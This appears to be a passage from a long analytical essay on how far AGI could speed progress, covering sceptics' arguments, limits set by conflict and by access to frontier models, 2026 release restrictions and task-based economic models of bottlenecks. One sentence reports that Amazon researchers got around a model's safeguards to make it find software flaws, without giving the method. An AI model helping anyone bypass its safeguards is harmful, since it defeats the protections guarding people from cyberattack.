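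In a note on a different set of Anthropic figures, Narayanan warned against equating automated tasks with faster progress. He wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. METR's estimate is better evidence than a count of automated tasks because it concerns the rate of improvement. It suggests that invention is less limited than Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025. But they had said their conclusion would hold however fast AI methods improved, because innovation and diffusion would still be slow.

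In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who use their own argument too lazily. Such people point to slow clinical trials and consider the discussion finished, when the next step is to ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make the trials faster. They announced a research organisation, STABL, that will study bottlenecks and how to relieve them. They also criticise AI executives for expecting superintelligence to remove such obstacles, citing Amodei's century of progress compressed into a few years. That is unfair to Amodei, who named five limits on intelligence and proposed ways to speed up trials. Amodei and his critics now all want to reform drug testing, and they still disagree mainly about whether such reforms will take years or decades.

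### A ceiling on intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has a more radical objection. He wrote in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that people are wrong to picture it as a quantity that can grow without limit. He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

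An engine's efficiency is also a conversion ratio. It is the share of the fuel's energy that the engine turns into work, and it cannot exceed 100%. For a mind, the input is information and the output is skill or understanding. Suppose people achieve a fraction *e* of what anyone could achieve in some field with the information available. A perfect reasoner with the same information could then do at most 1/*e* times as well. Greater intelligence could therefore improve results by at most 25% if *e* is 80%, but could make them twenty times as good if *e* is 5%. Chollet thinks that individual people are slightly below the limit and that the remaining gains are small. But nobody has measured *e*, and it probably differs enormously between fields.

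The weather is chaotic, which is one of the limits Amodei named, and it shows what a real bound looks like. If errors in measuring today's weather double every *T* days, an initial error δ reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after

*t* = *T* log₂(Δ / δ)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. A more intelligent forecaster cannot get around this, because the missing ingredient is information. Narayanan used the year-ahead forecast as an example in his keynote, and he believes that a surprising number of tasks are similar.

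In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that follow from this belief. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that events are already proving both predictions false, but the evidence cited there is too weak to show this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and projected that they would catch up by mid-2027. The prediction would be false only if the models then went well past those forecasters. On persuasion, the critic cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually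 persuaded people better than human debaters did. But changing their minds in a debate does people no harm, so the result is little evidence that AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

The same critic has a better counterexample in protein structure. Human methods for predicting protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, but DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the plateau was far from the limit. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that people keep mistaking the best performance so far for the best possible. In 1980, for example, professional pundits seemed to be the best political forecasters. Researchers later found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

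Even if Chollet is right, AI could have very large effects, because a bound on intelligence does not limit speed, memory or the number of copies. The economist Noah Smith accepts that people may be near the limit in some kinds of judgment, but he thinks AI could still transform production. He argues that AI workers are easy to copy, and that AI can absorb data from thousands of sensors in a factory and try many small improvements that no single worker would notice. AI may also learn patterns too complex for people to put into words, as language models did with language.

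Chollet answers that people can already get most of these advantages from tools such as computers. Chess suggests that a person with a tool may not keep up with an AI working alone. For some years a person working with a computer could beat the best computer playing alone, but since about 2013 the human partner has added nothing. Still, making many copies of an AI would help more in some fields than in others. A thousand AI diagnosticians would help a country that is short of doctors, even if none of them were better than a good doctor. But a thousand AI forecasters with the same polls and training would tend to make the same mistake about an election.

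### Problems that are conflicts

Many rich cities are short of homes, although builders know how to put up flats. Nearby homeowners often oppose new homes, and they vote. More intelligence would not obviously help, because the owners may understand the situation and still prefer fewer neighbours.

Climate change is a larger example of the same problem. Engineers can generate electricity without burning coal, and economists have long recommended a price on carbon. But a country bears the full cost of cutting its emissions and shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, $4 of it in the country that emits it. A purely self-interested government there would refuse to spend $100 to avoid that tonne, although the world would gain $100 overall. AGI could calculate these figures more accurately, but the government would still have the same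 reason to refuse. Oil exporters would lose from a rapid transition even if everyone else gained, and people alive today would pay to benefit people not yet born. More data would not settle how much those future people should count, because that is a question about values.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, are also pessimistic. They write that emissions must fall by 18% before the end of the decade to give the world even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Meanwhile, AI's energy demand will rise to 3% of global consumption by 2030, and fossil fuels will supply most of the increase. They call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless", so they think AGI would arrive too late even if it could solve the problem.

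The energy argument is weaker than it looks, because three per cent is plausible for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. The timing argument depends on the goal. AGI in 2035 would be too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, a limit the world is about to pass. It could still affect whether warming reaches 2.8°C by 2100, a possibility Hattiangadi and colleagues cite, because each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming.

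The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the promise of AGI serves a political purpose. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say this vagueness helps the people selling it raise private and public money while avoiding accountability. They point out that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They also cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone wants to paper over when that person promises or threatens AGI.

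Schmidt's remark illustrates the danger, since it turns an uncertain forecast into a reason to put off a decision. The financial motive is also real. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress came out about two weeks before a planned stock-market listing that, Salvaggio reports, aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. But a motive for making a claim is not evidence that it is false, and some claims, such as Amodei's medical forecasts, are specific enough to check.

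The best reply to the argument from conflict is that technology can change people's incentives. In the example above, the country refuses a cut that costs $100 a tonne. If AI helped engineers lower the cost to $3, the country would make the cut without a treaty. New industries also create new interests, since battery makers will lobby for batteries as hard as miners do for coal.

AI might improve bargaining as well. A deal that would benefit every party can still fail because nobody finds the right terms or because the parties don't trust one another. AI could search through many more combinations of payments and deadlines than human negotiators can. It could also use satellite images to check whether countries were making the emissions cuts they had promised. Better monitoring would make cheating riskier, and so make promises more believable.

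These replies work best for problems in which everyone could gain. They do little for territorial disputes, where there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting on. Some deals fail because nobody can guarantee that they will be kept. For example, a government can promise a coal region thirty years of support, but the next government can cancel it. Cheap clean energy reduces demand for oil and coal, but this also lowers their price, which encourages someone else to burn them.

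### Which sceptical claims 2026 has overtaken

Several of these sceptics also made claims about what AI can do, some of which are out of date. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects apparently unrelated fields, though he made an exception for narrow areas of mathematics. AI's results in mathematics are now too substantial to treat as an exception. In 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Hanna and Bender's 2025 description of chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words doesn't fit systems that can solve such problems.

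Hattiangadi and colleagues went further in November 2026 and wrote that there was no evidence that AI was even remotely likely to work out how to build AGI. METR's estimate is uncertain, but it is some evidence. Hattiangadi and colleagues also argued that machines are unlikely to solve this problem because people haven't. That is a poor general rule after a year in which AI solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

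In December 2025, Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he instead expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers will extend to AI research, which will then speed up everything else.

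It is doubtful that AI's success on problems with checkable answers will extend to open-ended ones. A proof can be judged by whether it is correct, but a research project must also be worth doing. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, there will be much less reason to doubt AI's judgment.

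Evidence of this kind would weaken Chollet's argument most, because each field in which AI goes far beyond the best people is one in which people were not near the limit. It would not refute the argument from slow adoption, since only rapid change in hospitals, courts or other high-stakes institutions would count strongly against that. The argument from conflict does not depend on AI being weak, because a superintelligent adviser to the country in the climate example would still report that a $100 cut saves the country $4.

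## The case that access would decide who benefits

A superintelligent adviser would also be useful only to the governments that had one. On the access-limit view, even if AGI could solve nearly any problem, its benefits would go to people who could use it or get what it produced, and companies and governments would largely decide who those people were. Electricity is a common comparison. By 1930 nearly 90% of urban homes in the United States had it but only about 10% of farms did, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. It would have worked just as well on the farms, but private utilities saw little profit in wiring customers who lived miles apart, and connecting them took years of federal loans.

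Price, scarcity and lack of permission exclude people in different ways. Price excludes a shop owner who can't afford the model she needs. Scarcity excludes a company that has the money but whose supplier has no spare chips to run the model. Lack of permission excludes anyone whom a developer or government has decided not to serve, whatever they offer to pay. Customers may find it hard to tell which applies, because a developer that is short of chips can raise its prices, tighten its usage limits or serve its favoured customers first.

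The remedies differ too. A subsidy would help the shop owner, but while the supply of chips is fixed, subsidies for some customers push up the price and leave less for others. A subsidy also wouldn't help a researcher whose nationality bars her from using the model.

### Why the best models could become scarce

In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument that access will get harder. He expects tokens to be abundant for older models but not for the newest ones. He was answering a belief, common outside San Francisco, that tokens will soon be abundant and that the future belongs to whoever uses them best.

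He begins with security. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so a careful developer gives it to defenders first, then to customers it has vetted, and to the public only when better models exist. Governments have their own reasons to like this arrangement. An intelligence agency may know of unpatched flaws that it wants to keep using, and it would like to learn before everyone else which of them a new model can detect.

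Developers also fear copying. A thief could take a model's parameters from a poorly guarded data centre, so companies are wary of running their best models in countries with weak security. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in, by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Leicht cites reports that distillation partly explains the success of developers that are six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek. A company with only six months to earn back the cost of a model will want to know who its customers are and to limit what they can extract.

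Computing costs make AI unlike ordinary software. Microsoft can supply another copy of a program for almost nothing, so it wants every customer it can reach. But an AI model needs chips for every answer, and chips serving one customer cannot serve another at the same time. Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of chips that it sought capacity at a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. He does not expect efficiency to solve the problem, because next year's best model will cost more than this year's did, even if this year's becomes cheap by then.

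The last part of the argument is that once American officials have a formal role in releasing models, they could use it to win concessions on other matters, much as the Trump administration has threatened to withhold intelligence during trade negotiations. They could also give American companies first claim on tokens from American models.

Leicht expects these pressures to create a queue. A new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that had passed identity and security checks. Everyone else would get it a few months later, mostly through limited products such as chatbots. They would get unrestricted use only once the model's successor was being released in the same order.

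The cost of computation explains why access would be expensive, but only security fears or government pressure would explain why a developer would turn away a German bank that offered more than an American one. Fear of distillation is a much stronger reason to limit bulk use by unknown customers than to limit a doctor who asks twenty questions a day. Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game. This is roughly true on any given day, but companies keep adding chips, and he proposes more data centres as one of the remedies.

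### Countries without their own models

Leicht's forecast matters most for countries without a frontier developer. His later essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that people in San Francisco worry too much about becoming a "permanent underclass" and that people elsewhere worry too little. If AI makes American workers poorer, they can vote for a government that taxes or regulates the companies responsible. Workers in Poland or Kenya cannot elect a government that can tax OpenAI's profits in California, but they may still face criminals equipped with AI, and their employers may lose export orders to foreign firms that use it.

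Leicht does not think these countries would necessarily become poorer than they are now. They might keep growing but fall further behind. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, raises a similar worry. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, before which there was almost no income gap between regions of the world, and warns that AI could split the world again unless governments act to share its benefits.

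Whether a delay in access could have such large effects depends on what the leaders do with their head start. Leicht writes that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound. Suppose two otherwise identical economies both grow at a rate *g* a year, and one gets each new model *L* years after the other. The leader's income is then

(1 + *g*)ᴸ

times the follower's. With growth of 20% a year, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario for developing countries, a two-month lag makes the leader about 3% richer. The gap then stays at 3%. It compounds only if being ahead also makes the leader grow faster.

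Leicht gives two reasons to expect a lasting divide. First, AI companies use their best models to build better ones and their revenue to buy more chips, so their lead in AI may widen. Second, in some activities only relative ability counts. A farmer can benefit from a model that gives good advice about soil even if a better one exists. A bank defending itself against hackers may get little from a good model if the hackers have a better one, because the hackers need to find only one flaw the bank has missed. The argument for a lasting divide is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity and financial trading than for farming or schools.

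He advises countries not to protect second-rate domestic models from competition, since that would burden every local business that had to use them. He proposes that American allies offer cheap energy to US data centres on their territory in return for a contractual right to the best models. If an AI company broke the contract, the host country could cut off the power. If the US government forced the company to break it, the government would face complaints from its own technology industry.

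That bargain might suit a rich country with spare electricity, but it would do much less for a poor one whose hospitals lose power every week. Leicht says little about such poor countries and writes mainly about "middle powers", which have advanced economies but no frontier AI.

### The token divide and the tokenocracy

Within a country, access depends largely on budgets. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access. One reason to think he is right is that when the price of a token halves, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes saves almost nothing, while a company that runs AI agents all day can afford to run twice as many. Both are better off, but the difference in how much AI they use has grown.

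Many people will also depend on models they never pay for directly. A small clinic, for example, may use a scheduling program whose maker pays for the model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure behind such programs will determine whether a few large firms or many entrepreneurs build them. If a model company favoured its own scheduling program, the clinic could miss out on a better one without knowing it existed.

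Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, uses the word "tokenocracy" for a society in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. His clearest examples in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) come from the law. Landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't. People in deportation proceedings are 35 percentage points less likely to be deported if they have a lawyer. AI could help people who don't have one. In one study he cites, law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over those of other law professors 75% of the time. But if only large law firms have good AI, it will widen the gap.

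Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a minimum number of tokens, which he calls a Token Floor. The Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified companies, and each person would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the largest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises telephone and broadband connections.

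The fund could pay for only a very small floor. It spends roughly $8 billion a year, which would be about $2 a month for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. An allowance of $10 a month would cost about $41 billion a year. Restricting it to people on low incomes would cut the cost, but it would no longer be a floor for everyone.

It is also unclear how much a small allowance would help against a richer opponent. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have equally good cases. The tenant spends *x* on AI, the landlord spends *y*, and the tenant's chance of winning is

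*p* = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

where *r* measures how much extra spending helps. If the landlord spends 99 times as much and *r* is 1, the tenant wins 1% of the time. If *r* is 0.2, which means that the first few dollars buy most of the useful help, the tenant wins about 29% of the time. Nobody has measured *r* for AI in court. It is probably low in a routine eviction, where the tenant mainly needs to know the rules and meet the deadlines, and higher in a patent case with thousands of documents to search.

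Sam Altman has proposed a related idea, "Universal Basic Compute", in which every citizen would get a monthly share of a future OpenAI model such as GPT-7. Frazier objects that this would make everyone depend on a single private company, which is why his own tokens would work with any certified provider. Altman's version might have an advantage when chips are scarce, because a guaranteed share of a model's capacity stays the same when the price of tokens rises, while a fixed sum of money buys fewer of them. Frazier also rejects a plan by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to spread the benefits of AI through auctions, because an auction doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

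None of these proposals would help a user who is refused permission, and a US programme would do nothing for people abroad. A personal allowance also wouldn't meet the needs of those who check AI on the public's behalf. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Frazier said that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, produced a 91-page report on an AI incident without pay and without all the relevant files. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 worth of credits they used, and evaluators in that position depend on the company's goodwill.

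### The restricted releases of 2026

Restricted release predates these worries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. In 2026 the restrictions covered more capable models, and the US government began to impose some of those restrictions.

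On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared a rise in large cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a programme for securing important software, gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use, so lack of permission, not price, kept everyone else out. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Leicht reports that the US government had earlier resisted an expansion, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

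President Trump signed an executive order on early government access the same day. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer to let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public could wait longer than the government's 30 days because trusted partners also get the model before the public does, though Leicht describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

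The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. RUSI objects mainly to the secrecy. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published law, whereas nobody outside the US government can see the American threshold.

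The government soon used stronger powers than the order suggested it had. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the action a misunderstanding and said that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

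A report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws, led to the suspension. Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, after two weeks, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and a weaker model answered those instead.

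OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) said that a small group of partners would get the new models first and that OpenAI had told the government who they were. The group had 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default". The models became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

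### How much short restrictions matter

The obvious reply to Leicht is that these restrictions ended quickly. After Mythos Preview was announced, the public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. It waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return and 13 days for GPT-5.6. Delays this short would make little difference to a hospital that takes three years to adopt new software. Leicht predicted a delay of a few months before everyone had a new model, but the waits in June and July lasted weeks.

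However, the delays came one after another. Ordinary customers could use a Mythos-class model from Anthropic on only about three of the 85 days between 7 April and 1 July. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios. Fable 5 gives other users much of Mythos 5's general ability, but not the hacking skills that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

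The suspension also made access harder to rely on. A company that builds its customer service around a model needs it to work every day. RUSI argues that the June directive showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and expects this to encourage European projects and the use of open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The nineteen-day suspension may therefore affect investment for years, even if no similar order follows.

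Competition makes it harder for any one company to keep an ability scarce. Anthropic expected in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models also follow the frontier within months. Leicht doubts that this will last, because followers are falling behind in access to chips and Chinese companies seem to be retreating from open release. If he is wrong, most people will get most abilities after a short wait, but they will still be at a disadvantage wherever success depends on having the newest model.

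Some restrictions also prevent harm. Anthropic reported that its first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June. If it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have used it to look for the same flaws at the same time. But Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now slower than finding them, so the partners' head start protects people only to the extent that someone uses it to install patches.

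The evidence that the June directive prevented harm is much weaker. When Anthropic tested the examples in the Amazon report, many less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these tests are right, cutting off Fable 5 took little away from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a product to defend, although it had also withheld Mythos Preview from paying customers for safety reasons. The government may have had evidence that it did not share.

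Leicht accepts that many security fears are genuine, and his first remedy is to make the world safer so that developers have less reason to restrict models. If companies that make biological materials screened their orders properly, for instance, a model with advanced knowledge of biology would be less dangerous to release.

### Benefiting without access

People often benefit from technology they cannot use. A patient doesn't need a microscope to benefit from a blood test, and she wouldn't need AGI to take a drug that AGI had designed. The Glasswing results are already an example. Someone who has never heard of Mythos is safer if it finds a flaw in their bank's software and the bank fixes it. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a few hundred users of a restricted model may protect a large part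 of the world's population.

AI's benefits spread most easily when it produces knowledge. Once a mathematical proof or a better method of growing rice is public, any number of people can use it. A drug is harder to share, because the company that owns the patent can charge a high price. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 and cost over $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350, but most African patients still went without for years because they lacked affordable medicine and clinics to provide it. AI could repeat this pattern if it designed drugs that only rich health systems could buy, even if patients elsewhere had access to the AI itself.

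Legal advice and tutoring are different because the AI's work is what people need. A tenant doesn't benefit from her landlord's chatbot, but she may not need her own subscription, since a legal aid office with a good model could help thousands of tenants. Similarly, one doctor's access could serve all of that doctor's patients. Counting subscribers would miss these tenants and patients.

People without access to AI can end up worse off when their competitors have it. A small exporter may lose customers to a rival that uses AI to cut its costs, although those customers gain from the lower prices. The same model can help people without access as consumers and harm them as workers or business owners.

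Leicht admits that some benefits would reach countries without frontier AI, but argues that the people with access will shape what the AI produces. If the best models go mainly to American companies, those companies may use them to develop treatments for conditions common among well-insured Americans before treatments for sleeping sickness. This is a serious problem, but solving it does not require giving everyone access. One well-funded laboratory working on sleeping sickness could make a discovery that helps every patient, if it can use the models and someone pays to make and deliver the drug.

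## How far bottlenecks limit the gain

A laboratory working on sleeping sickness would still have to go through slow steps such as clinical trials, however good its AI was. People disagree about how much a few such steps hold back everything else. Economists have a standard way to calculate this, but their answers range from a modest gain to incomes that become infinite before 2060.

### The task model

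Economists who study automation treat any large piece of work, such as developing a drug or running an economy, as a set of tasks. Total output is a kind of average of the tasks:

*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^θ + *a*₂*Y*₂^θ + …)^(1/θ)

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the outputs of single tasks, and the weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on add up to 1. When θ (theta) is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the tasks with the lowest output matter more.

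Suppose two tasks have equal weights and an output of 1 each, and a machine makes one of them a million times more productive. Total output rises to about 500,000 if θ is 1, and to 1,000 if θ is 0. If θ is −1, it rises to just under 2, and even an infinitely productive machine couldn't raise it above 2. This last case is like a job made up of two tasks that take an hour each. If a machine does one of them instantly, the job still takes an hour, so the worker can finish at most twice as many jobs.

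Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), instead of θ, so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of ½. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that total output falls to zero if any task stops. Even infinite output on some tasks leaves the total finite. The economist Michael Kremer named a related theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked. Aghion, Jones and Jones brought the idea into the economics of AI, suggesting that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

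### Research with infinitely good machines

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, used the task model to quantify what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In his version, people can do every research task, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only if that is cheaper, and it divides its money to make the fastest progress. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on their productivity at those tasks, and on θ.

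Suppose first that machines improve but take over no new tasks. If they become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

[1 − *s*(1 − λ^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

and *s* is the share of the research budget that laboratories spend on machines. In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending pays for people, so *s* is roughly one-third. With θ = −1, machines ten times as good speed up progress 1.7 times, and machines a hundred times as good speed it up 2.0 times. Infinitely good machines reach the limit of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

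Even 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because much of that third of the budget goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44 times. A gain of that size would raise growth from 1.8% a year to about 2.6%. Over 150 years, living standards would rise nearly fiftyfold instead of about fifteenfold.

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. Suppose machines start with a fraction γ of all research tasks, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they had. The speed-up is then

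[λ^(−*b*) *s* (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*)

The table applies this formula to Jones's illustrative case, in which θ is −1 and machines start with half of the tasks and account for a third of spending.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as good | Machines 100 times as good | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
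| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

The share of human research tasks that AI takes over matters much more than how well it does them. Infinitely good AI that takes over only a quarter of the tasks makes research 4 times as fast, while AI that makes machines only ten times as good but takes over 80% of the tasks makes it nearly 10 times as fast.

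Amodei forecasts at least a tenfold acceleration in biology. With these numbers, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about 53% of what human researchers do, even if it did that work infinitely well. Jones concludes that a "country of geniuses" would not speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks needed something other than a computer. Amodei could answer that his virtual biologist would also do many of those tasks, by directing robots in the laboratory. They would then disagree about what share of a biologist's work AI and robots can do, which can be measured.

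The figures in the table are initial speed-ups. If each discovery makes the next one harder, as seems true of computer chips and economic growth as a whole, the long-run gain is smaller. Benjamin Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks limit progress in each field and slow fields limit progress overall. If researchers cured cancer but made no progress on heart disease or dementia, people would live only a few years longer on average.

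### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results depend heavily on θ. With a third of the budget spent on machines, infinitely good machines would make progress 3.4 times as fast if θ were −½, but only 1.7 times as fast if it were −4.

The best evidence for a θ near −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which compared research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated how a team's output depends on its members. They found a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1. This is good evidence that weak members hold back strong ones, but weaker evidence about machines, because the study varied the people in a team and not its equipment. A laboratory may also find it easier to reorganise its work around a very good machine than around one brilliant colleague.

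Jones adds an example from economics, his own field. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This rules out an ordinary average, under which such a large improvement in even a minor task would have transformed the field. But it does not show that θ is −1. The gain may have been small because inverting matrices was always a small part of economics.

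The median also hides differences between fields. Jones thinks that a superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because almost all the tasks are cognitive. He expects much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. This is a quantitative version of the domain-limit view, and it does not depend on any ceiling on intelligence.

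### The same logic for a whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, have applied the task model to the American economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

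(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of ½, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the cognitive work that someone could do from a computer, which they assume is a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 50% with an elasticity of ½, but by only about 19% with their preferred value of 0.3.

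The elasticity matters as much here as θ does in research. Conversable Economist's blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a calculation from an essay by Charles Jones. The blogger is managing editor of the journal that published the essay. In the calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which now counts as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%, which fits an elasticity of 0.2. The same change would double output with an elasticity of ½ and multiply it by eight with ¾.

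Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low elasticity between tasks. First, most studies of how easily machines replace workers find an elasticity below 1. The average in one review of these studies is 0.3, while recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because those studies also count cases in which a task moved from workers to machines. Second, spending on computers has followed the pattern expected when the elasticity is below 1, in which people buy more of something that becomes very cheap but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Computing power has become vastly cheaper, and the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

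The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reach a similar conclusion by dividing the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Physical capacity lets people change the world, and intelligence lets them do it well, so each is worth less without the other. AI can grow as fast as computing does, but buildings, trucks and human hands cannot. Extra intelligence therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. This differs from Chollet's ceiling because it would happen even if minds could improve forever. Adding physical capacity would raise the limit. In the example with two equal tasks, intelligence alone can at most double output, but doubling physical capacity as well would allow up to four times the original output.

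### Why one-third gives 1.5 in one paper and 2.25 in the other

Benjamin Jones's 2.25 and Jones and Tonetti's 1.5 seem to come from the same assumptions of a share of one-third, infinite productivity and an elasticity of ½. The figures differ because Benjamin Jones lets the laboratory spend the money it saves.

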